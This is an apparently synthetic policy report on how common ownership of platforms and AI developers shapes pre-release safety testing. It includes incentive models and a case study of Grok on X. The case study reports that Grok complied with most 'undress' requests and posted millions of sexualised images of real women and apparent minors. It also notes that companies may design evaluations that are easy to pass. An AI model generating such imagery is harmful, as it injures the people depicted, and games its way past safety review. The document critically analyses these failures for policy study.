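# Common ownership of platforms and AI model developers: effects on safety review

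## Who owns the platform, who builds the model, and who reviews its safety

SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk controls, owns both the social network X and the company that builds Grok, a chatbot that X offers to its users. SpaceX therefore decides whether each new version of Grok is safe enough to release and whether X should carry it. If X were independent, its managers could ask for Grok's test results, insist on changes, or decline to carry it, as they could with any other supplier's product.

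Google and Meta each own both a platform and a model developer. A platform is a service through which AI models reach users: an operating system, app store, social network, messaging service, cloud or coding tool. A model developer is a company or division that trains general-purpose AI models. Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns two successive stages of supply, as when an oil company owns refineries and petrol stations. Here the two stages are the model and the platform. This matters for safety because somebody has to check a model before the public gets it, and a company that owns both stages employs everyone who checks it.

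Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped 25 AI companies and the 300 pairings among them, and found that developers and cloud companies mostly worked together through strategic partnerships. Aguirre hypothesized that companies' reasons for integrating include securing computing power for large training runs, avoiding the expense of arranging joint research by contract, and maintaining secrecy, but these hypotheses still needed testing. Aguirre also thought integration could help or hinder oversight. An integrated company publishes less about what it buys and from whom, which makes reporting rules harder to enforce, but it may find strict privacy and cybersecurity standards easier to meet.

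### The three reviews

A finished model goes through up to three safety reviews before people can use it. Different staff conduct each review, and they differ in what they know and in their power to reject the model.

The developer does pre-release testing itself, before anyone outside the company uses the model. Its staff have more access than any other reviewer. They can test early versions without safeguards, consult the training records, and try as often as they like to provoke the model into explaining, say, how to make a weapon. The developer can also prevent the most harm, because if the results are bad it can retrain the model, add filters, or keep it off every platform by shelving it.

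In deployment review, the platform's staff assess the risks of adding a given model to their service. They need the developer's test results and facts about the service that the developer may not have, such as how many users are children, what the model will be able to read and post, and how quickly a bad output would spread. An image generator that looks tolerable in a laboratory is riskier on a network where anyone can publish the results at once. The sexualised Grok images that appeared on X in late 2025 and early 2026, which The Jerusalem Post described, showed this risk. The platform's staff can keep a model off the service, limit it to adults or remove a function, but they cannot prevent the developer from releasing it somewhere else.

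In admission review, a platform decides whether a rival model developer may put its app in the platform's store, offer its chatbot inside the messaging service, or use some feature of the phone. The reviewers usually work from what the rival submits: the app, its documentation and answers to their questions. They seldom see the model's internals, since few developers would give a competitor that access. A refused model is still available by other routes, but its developer loses the users it would have reached through the platform. On a very large platform, that loss may hurt the developer more than a bad test result.

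When a platform's owner builds no models, deployment review and admission review are nearly the same job, because every model comes from outside. Once the owner has its own model, that model goes through deployment review while rivals' models go through admission review, with no guarantee that the company applies the same standard to both. Common ownership also brings pre-release testing and deployment review closer together. Two separate companies would do them independently, but in an integrated company both sets of reviewers answer to the same chief executive. One benefit is that an integrated company can show its platform staff everything its testers found, whereas an independent platform sees only what its contract entitles it to see.

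### Who owns what in late 2026

| Platform owner | Platforms | Model developer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | X, Cursor | SpaceXSI, formerly xAI and SpaceXAI (Grok) | Full ownership |
| Google | Android, Google Cloud | Google (Gemini) | Full ownership |
| Meta | WhatsApp, Instagram | Meta (Meta AI) | Full ownership |
| Microsoft | Windows, Azure cloud | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Stake of about 24% |
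| Amazon | Amazon's cloud | Anthropic (Claude) | Stake of 14.6%, no votes |
| Google | Google Cloud | Anthropic (Claude) | Stake of 13.4%, no votes |
| Apple | iPhone operating system | Google (Gemini) | Contract |

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Grok's developer, then called xAI, acquired X effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX accounts for both mergers as transactions between entities under common control, meaning that Musk already controlled the companies involved. The merger dates therefore matter less for safety review than one might expect, because Musk could settle a disagreement between X and xAI even before they had a single owner.

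The mergers also combined the companies' finances. SpaceX now reports X and Grok's developer as one AI unit, with revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Outside shareholders have little say in how SpaceX runs that unit. SpaceX told investors that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval, including board elections.

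The developer was still called xAI during the Grok image scandal, but its name has changed twice since the SpaceX merger. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that it became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October it became SpaceXSI, for "SpaceX Super Intelligence", according to the Russian-language report *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence* (2026).

Google runs Android and Meta runs WhatsApp, and both companies build their own AI models. Partial ownership is harder to interpret, because a shareholder can have a large financial interest in a developer without the power to direct it.

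Anthropic is the clearest example. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if all were converted, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%. Neither company's shares carry votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, so neither Amazon nor Google can elect a director who would hurry a release. Google also gains only about 13 cents when Anthropic's value rises by a dollar, compared with the full dollar when Gemini's does.

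Amazon and Google have other ways to pressure Anthropic. Customers who bought Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% from January to September 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that they may put their own computing needs first. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. Khan was giving her opinion as a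 former regulator, and a prospectus lists possible risks, so neither statement is evidence that a cloud company has interfered with Anthropic's safety testing.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger and has been shrinking. OpenAI put it at roughly 27% in October 2025, after a restructuring in which Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI, according to TechCrunch. The stake was 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report on a Microsoft filing. Microsoft did not explain the drop. Payments tie the two companies together more closely than shares do, and much of the dependence is on Microsoft's side. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September, nearly 11% of its total revenue. In *Microsoft’s AI Sales Mostly Come From OpenAI, Disclosures Show*,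 Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June, even though Microsoft also backed Anthropic and developed its own models.

Apple comes closest to a platform owner that buys its AI from outside. It chose to partner with Google rather than spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a comparable model, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). But the roles of platform owner and model developer still overlap. Aguirre's 2024 map already listed Apple as a developer of smaller models, and Google owns Android, the main rival to the iPhone's operating system.

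Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees these partial ties as an efficient division of labour in which platforms supply capital and computing while developers supply expertise. Barnett argues that most developers deal with several platforms at once, which lowers the risk that any one platform can shut competitors out. The recent filings partly support this, since Anthropic sells Claude through three competing clouds and OpenAI is free to use cloud companies other than Microsoft. But Barnett is writing about competition, and mainly about partnerships between independent companies, so the argument has much less force for Grok and X, where SpaceX is on both sides of the deal. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral sees the same overlapping shareholdings as aligning competitors' incentives without any agreement.

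### Developers that move into applications

Model developers also build or buy the applications through which people use their models. According to Brookings, margins are falling because rival models have become so alike that developers struggle to charge a premium for them, so developers look to applications to pay for their data centres. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, a programming tool, in February 2025, it began competing with Cursor, a coding tool that ran largely on Anthropic's models and whose maker was one of Anthropic's best customers. By early 2026 Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares.

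A developer in this position can cut off an application by withholding the model. Anthropic did this in 2025 to Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy. Anthropic's chief science officer gave a commercial reason and did not appeal to safety, saying it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. That August, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI had been using to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

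SpaceX then bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, completing the $60 billion all-stock purchase in August 2026, according to SlashGear's *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX* (2026). Anysphere had built Cursor largely on a SpaceX competitor's models. The purchase gave SpaceX, which already owned Grok, a second platform and a say over which models that platform offers programmers.

### Two suspected conflicts

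Critics of common ownership have reason to worry that a company may be too lenient with its own model and too strict with rivals' models. Having spent billions of dollars on training, and with a network of users waiting, the company may cut its model's pre-release testing short or approve it too easily in deployment review. It may also use admission review to keep out a competing chatbot over dangers that it tolerates in its own.

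A platform owner that reviews its own model too leniently puts users and bystanders at risk, and one that reviews competitors' models too strictly hurts those competitors and the people who would have chosen their products. Either bias is hard to prove from a single decision, because a quick approval may come from staff who know the model unusually well, and a refusal on safety grounds may be correct. Better evidence would be unequal treatment, such as managers overruling reviewers to release the company's own model, or safety rules that apply only to outside developers.

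## How common ownership changes the incentive to test

A company that tests a model before release pays for the test, waits for the results and may have to shelve the product. In return, it avoids some costly releases. The amount it saves depends on its harm share, the part of a release's expected harm that the company itself bears through liability, fines or lost users. If a release has an expected harm of $100 million and the developer would bear $20 million of that, its harm share is 20%. When a developer and a platform merge, their owner bears both harm shares, so it loses more from a dangerous release. But the owner also collects both revenues and has both launch schedules to keep, so it also loses more if it delays or cancels a release.

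### What sets the harm share

Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the standard economic argument. A company that always has to pay for all the harm it causes will keep spending on precautions until another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm, which is also the best level of spending for society. But companies often pay less. Victims may not be able to identify who harmed them, and some companies cause more harm than they have money to pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Under the negligence rule, the dominant form of liability, a company pays only if it took less care than the court's standard required. A company that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit how widely it deploys a risky product.

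Users can punish a company without going to court. Shavell notes that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar point about AI companies that lose trust after a careless release. Neither mechanism offers much protection to people who never chose the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the company does not. According to the same report, incentives are likely to be weaker wherever harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

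The law also affects how the developer and the platform divide the cost of harm. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software, and its AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, argues that current product liability law makes it difficult to hold the provider of a defective model liable, and that any party with no exposure to liability will invest too little in prevention. Estimates of the share each company actually bears are largely guesswork. As of early 2025, the first of the two international reports found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

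### Two vetoes become one

A simple model with arbitrary numbers illustrates how a merger changes the release decision. It does not come from a published study.

A release earns the developer *g* and the platform *G*. With probability *p* the AI model is dangerous and does harm *H*. The developer's harm share is *a* and the platform's is *b*, so the developer expects to pay *apH* and the platform *bpH*. If the companies are separate and each can refuse, the release goes ahead only if both of these hold:

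*g* > *apH* and *G* > *bpH*

A merged company adds everything up and releases if:

*g* + *G* > (*a* + *b*)*pH*

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of harm worth 1,000, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. Expected harm is then 100, of which the developer bears 20, the platform 40, and outsiders the other 40.

| Revenue from release | Developer alone | Platform alone | Merged company |
|---|---|---|---|
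| *g* = 50, *G* = 20 | Releases (50 > 20) | Blocks (20 < 40) | Releases (70 > 60) |
| *g* = 30, *G* = 5 | Releases (30 > 20) | Blocks (5 < 40) | Blocks (35 < 60) |
| *g* = 10, *G* = 60 | Blocks (10 < 20) | Releases (60 > 40) | Releases (70 > 60) |

If the developer earns revenue of 50 from the model and the platform earns 20, an independent platform would make a net loss of 20 by carrying the model, so it refuses. After a merger, the developer's profit of 30 more than covers that loss, and the release goes ahead. If the two companies' revenue is the only benefit, the release is bad for society because the expected harm is 100 and the benefit is only 70.

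This result does not depend on the particular numbers. If both separate companies would approve a release, the merged company would too, because its condition for approval is the sum of theirs. But the merged company might also approve a release that one of the separate companies would have rejected. Where both companies had a working veto, a merger can therefore add releases but never remove one, at least as long as it leaves the revenues, the risk and the harm shares unchanged.

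Often, though, the platform cannot block a release. The developer may offer the model on its own website, and people then copy the output onto the social network, or a contract may oblige the platform to accept each new version. If the developer would earn 30 and the platform 5, a developer deciding alone releases the model and leaves the platform with an expected bill of 40. A merged company would count that bill and block the release. So the first question about any real merger is whether the platform could have refused the model beforehand. Even if it could not, the merger may still make release more likely. If the developer would earn 10 and the platform 60, the developer would have shelved the model on its own, but the merged company would release it because it also counts the platform's revenue.

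### Why separate companies may decide the same way

This analysis assumes that the two companies cannot pay each other. When the developer's revenue is 50 and the platform's is 20, the developer gains 30 from a release and the platform loses 20, so the developer could pay the platform 25 to carry the model and both would profit. When the revenues are 30 and 5, the platform could pay a developer that has the final say 20 to hold the model back, which is more than the 10 the developer would earn from a release and less than the 35 the platform would lose. If such deals are easy to make, separate companies release the same models that a merged company would, a result known as the Coase theorem.

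The deals are probably hard to make. The developer has seen the test results and wants the platform to say yes. If it can persuade the platform that the danger is 4% when it is really 10%, the platform expects to pay 16 instead of 40 and accepts the model without compensation. The parties would also have to write down what counts as adequate testing of a system whose failures nobody has seen yet. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) surveys the economics and describes agreements this hard to specify as a classic reason for companies to integrate instead.

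*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model to show that timing is a further obstacle. In the model, one developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot, and the businesses pay for accidents. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each business separately. It pays the whole cost of extra safety work but recovers only part of the value, because each negotiation splits the benefit of a safer chatbot. It may therefore spend too little, even though the businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more. Tsoy gets a similar result when the developer is also liable for accidents. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies or bad advice, but not catastrophic risk.

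A merger would solve this problem only for the business the developer merged with. A developer that sells through five platforms and buys one still has to bargain with the other four.

### What a test is worth

Now suppose that the developer will release the model unless a test reveals danger. The test costs *c* and always gives the right answer. Without it, the developer expects to make *g* − *apH*. With it, the developer releases only safe models and expects (1 − *p*)*g* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of the test to a developer acting alone:

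*p*(*aH* − *g*) − *c*

The developer recovers the cost of the test only when the model turns out to be dangerous. It then avoids its share of the harm but gives up its revenue from the model. Liability therefore rewards a company for finding out about a risk as well as for reducing it, a point that *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* makes about accident law in general.

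A merger adds the platform's side of the same calculation, together with *D*, what the platform loses while it waits:

*p*(*bH* − *G*) − *D*

With the same risk as before and *g* = 50, *G* = 100, *c* = 5 and *D* = 20, the test is worth 0.1 × (200 − 50) − 5 = 10 to the developer alone, so it tests. If the platform's harm share is 0.4, the merger adds 0.1 × (400 − 100) − 20 = 10 and doubles the value to 20. If the platform's harm share is only 0.1, its potential saving on harm equals its lost revenue, so the merger adds only the delay cost of 20. The value falls to −10 and the merged company skips the test, even though the test is worth 60 when everyone's losses are counted.

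In this example the merged company tests whenever *b* is above 0.2, but *b* must be above 0.3 for it to have more reason to test than the developer had. For a platform that the law shields from most claims, and whose users have no alternative, *b* could easily be below either threshold.

A merger can also remove the incentive to run a weaker test. Suppose the test catches only 40% of dangerous models. For the developer alone, it is still just worth running, at 0.4 × 15 − 5 = 1. For the merged company with *b* = 0.4, it is worth 0.4 × 45 − 25 = −7. The merger doubles the value of a perfect test but makes this one unprofitable, because the platform loses the same 20 from the delay however little the test finds. Since real safety tests miss things, this seriously weakens the argument that a bigger harm share leads to more testing.

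The incentive to test also depends on whether a company can release a model without testing it. If a law or a strict internal rule bars untested models from release, the company earns nothing unless it tests. Testing then delays no earlier launch, so the test is worth 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 40 to the developer alone and 0.9 × 150 − 5 = 130 to the merged company. The merged company will certainly test, but it also has a stronger motive to choose a test that the model will pass, because a pass brings it 150 in revenue rather than 50.

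### Why integration might improve testing

The basic model leaves out one advantage of a merger, which arises when a developer has too little money to pay for the harm it causes (the judgment-proof problem). Suppose the developer has assets of only 100. It cannot pay its 200 share of the harm, so the most it can lose is 100, and the value of testing drops from 10 to 0.1 × (100 − 50) − 5 = 0. A rich parent company could pay in full, which would restore the incentive to test, but only if courts can make the parent pay. Shavell lists vicarious liability, which holds one party liable for harm caused by another that it partly controls, among the possible responses to the problem.

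A merger may also make it harder for companies to blame each other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) describes how a company that builds on someone else's model can blame the supplier, while the supplier blames the way the company used it. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's dictation supplier updates its software, which becomes worse at transcribing a few medical terms for doctors with certain accents. Another supplier's model uses the resulting notes to predict sepsis, and it starts to miss high-risk patients. The sepsis company loses contracts and may not know that the dictation company exists.

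Hopkins and colleagues argue that a company that owned the whole chain would bear the cost of both the failure and the repair. It could test an update across all its products, release it in stages and go back to the old version without asking anyone's permission.

Testing also improves when the testers know how people will use the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only after deployment, and that the companies building on their models depend on them for information about the models' limits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that nobody in such a chain of companies has a complete picture of the system. A merged company can get closer to one because its testers can use the platform's records of its users to design tests, within the limits of privacy law. When a test finds a problem, the company can change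 the model or the platform, whichever works better.

Separate companies may also leave safety work to each other. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it and shares the revenue. They do not study mergers, but their equations allow a comparison between separate and merged companies. Suppose each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, the companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each company then adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5. A merged company would keep all the revenue, so it would add 0.5 units at each stage, for a total of 1.

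Regulation can make the separate companies' product even less safe. If a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.45, the developer stops investing because the specialist must make up the shortfall. The product ends up at 0.45, less safe than with no rule. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen requirements on both companies avoid the problem. A merged company would avoid it too, since in this example it already exceeds the standard. However, the model assumes that a safer product brings in more revenue, so merging would not produce this extra effort for harms that customers do not notice or care about.

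Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that developers with fewer competitors may take more account of safety risks, because they are under less pressure to release quickly and cut safety research. This argument may not apply to a merger between a developer and a platform, which need not reduce the number of developers. Vipra and Korinek also ask regulators to pay particular attention to vertical integration.

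### Why integration might weaken testing

Losing the platform's veto matters more when reviewers make mistakes. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organizations where one approval is enough to start a project with those that need two. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. If a second, equally good reviewer must also approve, only 9% of dangerous models get through, but the share of safe models rejected rises from 10% to 19%. By the paper's formula, if one model in ten is dangerous, the second review is worth having when a dangerous release loses more than about four times what a safe one gains. The second review is clearly worth having in the first example, where the harm is 1,000 and the revenue is 70.

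A merged company can keep both reviews, and many would. But the calculation assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they read the same test report and know that their shared chief executive has already announced the product, they will tend to approve the same dangerous models. In the extreme case, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Sah and Stiglitz leave out incentives, so their result covers only honest errors. Pressure from management would add to those errors.

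Shared launch dates are the *D* in the testing model. An independent platform that can choose among several developers loses little when one of them is late, because it can launch with another company's model. A platform that has built a new feature around its owner's model has to wait, which also holds up its advertising, its engineers and perhaps a new phone. The executive whom the testers ask for another month is also responsible for all of these. The developer's own deadlines matter whoever owns it, and the merger adds the platform's deadlines to them.

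Common ownership also makes bad test results less likely to reach outsiders. When an independent platform obtains the results, people outside the developer know about the problem, whereas a merged company can keep the results internal. Hopkins and colleagues say that integrated systems typically lack outside transparency unless regulation requires it, and that their owners have little incentive to admit fault or offer compensation. In the hospital example, an integrated supplier might blame how the hospital set up the software, or delay a repair that mattered to only a few patients.

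This secrecy can affect the tests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies want evaluations that make their products look safe, and may design ones that seem rigorous but are easy to pass. Failing an evaluation can hurt a company's reputation. An independent platform that expects to pay for part of any harm has reason to ask the developer for a harder test, but a merger between the two removes that outside customer. A written report of danger may also help a future plaintiff, which gives any company a reason to test less thoroughly.

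In Tsoy's model, businesses that compete using the same AI model generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. A merger that left the developer's own platform with less competition could also weaken that incentive. Tsoy does not model such a merger, so this is an inference from the result.

### What the formal economics of integration finds

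*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a formal analysis of a developer merging with a company that deploys its model. It models adaptation, the work of turning a general-purpose model into a useful application, but not safety testing, accidents or liability.

The analysis covers two periods. In the first, a deployer pays a developer a fee for each use of its model and decides how much effort to put into adapting it. Experience makes later work on the same model easier. In the second, a rival developer arrives, and the deployer can switch. If the deployer and the first developer merge, the fee disappears, so the deployer keeps more of the revenue from each use and puts in more effort in the first period. The merger also commits the deployer to its owner's model, even if the rival's would now be easier to adapt.

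Whether the merger helps depends on how much the deployer learns from experience with one particular model. The merger raises the two companies' joint profit, consumer welfare and total welfare if the deployer learns a lot, but it can reduce all three if the deployer learns little. With no learning, and at one set of values that Xu and colleagues use, their formulas give the merged company an effort of 6.25 in each period. The separate deployer's effort starts at about 3.1 and rises to about 14.1 once it switches to the rival. In this case, the merger doubles the initial effort but cuts later effort by more than half.

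If the merged company can use the rival's model for some of its work, it will do so where that model earns more, and consumers will be better off than if it could use only its own. But the company ignores losses to consumers and the rival, so it may stop using the rival's model too early.

Applying the finding about effort to safety testing requires assuming that users respond to testing too. A deployer adapts a model because users respond to a better product, but they may not respond to a test that prevented an accident they never heard about. The finding about switching applies to safety more easily, because an independent platform can switch to a rival's model that proves safer, unlike a platform tied to its owner's model.

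### What the small model leaves out

A merged company still doesn't pay for the harm that neither company paid for separately. In the first example, it makes 10 after paying its expected share of the harm, while outsiders expect to lose 40. If liability covered all the harm, so that *a* and *b* added up to 1, a merged company that judged the risk correctly would release only models whose revenue exceeded their expected harm. A second veto could then do no good and would sometimes block a worthwhile release. The case for keeping the platform independent is therefore strongest when the companies are liable for only a small share of the harm.

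The model also leaves out races between developers, which make any delay more damaging to a developer, and the profit a platform owner might make by shutting out rival AI models. The harm shares are fixed in the model, although a merger can change them, because a victim may find it easier to sue one company than two, or harder to prove what happened inside the merged company.

The most doubtful assumption may be that managers act on expected costs. Managers whose bonuses depend on this year's launch may give little weight to a lawsuit five years away, and an owner with firm control may be convinced that the critics are wrong. If the person in charge believes the danger is 1% when it is really 10%, the merged company in the first example would expect to pay 6 instead of 60, and almost any revenue would justify a release. A larger harm share is the main benefit of integration, but raising it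 from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the expected payment only to 9, which would do little to deter such a manager. An independent platform could still refuse the model if its own managers judged the risk better.

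## Grok on X: a platform that reviews its owner's model

At the end of December 2025, X gave users a new tool for altering photographs with Grok. xAI already owned X, so nobody outside Musk's control could refuse the tool on X's behalf. Over the next week and a half, Grok posted millions of sexualised images on X. Many were altered photographs of real women, and some appeared to show children. This is the best-documented case of a platform offering its owner's model. But most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind it comes from former employees, and the EU and British regulators investigating it have not yet decided whether X broke the law.

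### What X released and what it restricted

Grok has its own account on X. Users can tag the account with an instruction to alter a photograph they see, and Grok then posts the altered picture publicly. X also has a private Grok chat, and xAI offers Grok separately through an app and a website, as Yaşar (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*. The companies later restricted these ways of using Grok at different times and to different degrees.

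Users were undressing women in pictures with the @grok account months before the new editing feature arrived. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment for parents, dates the practice to June or July 2025. The feature appeared on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

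In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 pictures posted by Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. Musk's posts may explain only part of the rise, because the feature was very new.

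X first responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Grok's account also posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Yaşar attributes this admission to X, but the chatbot writes that account's replies, so it is unclear whether any manager approved the wording.

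On 8 January X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which critics described as charging for the abuse. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer let any user, including paying ones, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

These restrictions had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Common Sense Media's testers, using a free account on 15 January, could still get revealing deepfakes fairly easily. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images when users said outright that the people in them had not consented.

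The separate Grok app stayed more permissive, at least in some countries. X said the new block would apply where such images are illegal and xAI would do the same in the app. Washington Post reporters found that users in the United States could still make the images in the app. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content*, an October 2026 update from Britain's communications regulator, reports that xAI restricted the standalone service in January. Both accounts can be right if xAI applied the restriction country by country.

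### How many images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to classify the sample. According to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Applied to all 4.6 million images, these rates give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

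The sample is large, so chance adds little uncertainty to the first figure, whose 95% interval runs from about 2.97 million to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so its interval is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither interval accounts for mistakes by the AI tool, which could easily cause more error than chance does.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as in sexual positions. The Center did not look at the prompts or the original photographs. The 3 million therefore include an unknown number of pictures of invented people, pictures of people who had agreed, and edits of photographs that were already revealing. The figure measures how much sexualised material Grok produced, and the number of people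 harmed could be far lower.

The Center is also a long-standing opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But others got similar results. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which examined more than 20,000 images, found that 53% showed people in minimal attire and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 43%, close to the Times figure.

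AI Forensics also reported that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The Center's share was a quarter of that, but the Center counted only sexualised pictures of children, so the two figures are not comparable.

Conger and colleagues compare the total with Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because videos take more work to make than pictures, but Grok produced more than 43,000 sexualised images of women on an average day. Removal was also slow, with 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample still accessible on X on 15 January.

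### What the reviewers knew

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation, that staff at X and xAI knew about the danger beforehand. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of the two companies and obtained internal documents. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to their detailed questions.

xAI was responsible for pre-release testing. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The xAI figure comes from two of the people interviewed, although a later commentator, Suzanne Vergnolle, attributes it to internal documents. The team worked to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so the figure does not count everyone who might have worked on image abuse. A few senior leaders for product safety,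 AI safety and model behaviour were responsible for much of the remaining safety work. In early December, just before the editing tool reached X, three of them announced that they were leaving.

xAI originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when labelling training examples, so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two of the former employees said xAI had dropped that rule by the summer of 2025. From that spring onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

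If that estimate is roughly right, xAI would have learned little new from another round of testing. Its staff could see the danger in ordinary use for more than half a year, and the company still offered the function to everyone on X.

X was responsible for deployment review. Two of the former employees said its safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might be illegal. One technical reason for concern was that platforms usually find child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which would not include a picture Grok had just made. The safety staff also found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact.

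Musk was pressing xAI to make Grok more popular. After leaving a government post in May 2025, he was constantly at the company's offices and promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. Within weeks xAI released Ani, an animated companion instructed to be jealous and sexually forward and to keep users chatting. The reporters verified those instructions in the website's source code, so this detail does not rely on former employees' memories.

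Musk publicly denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok. He said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that xAI fixes the fault at once if someone tricks it into complying. The claim of immediate fixes is hard to reconcile with the nine days of mass use before the first restriction. However, most of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, and many may have been legal where users made them.

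### What X told EU regulators

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also required X to assess its risks in writing. Under the act, online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. They must do so every year, and again before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

None of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle also found that the reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform, which does little to protect a child whose photograph someone else alters.

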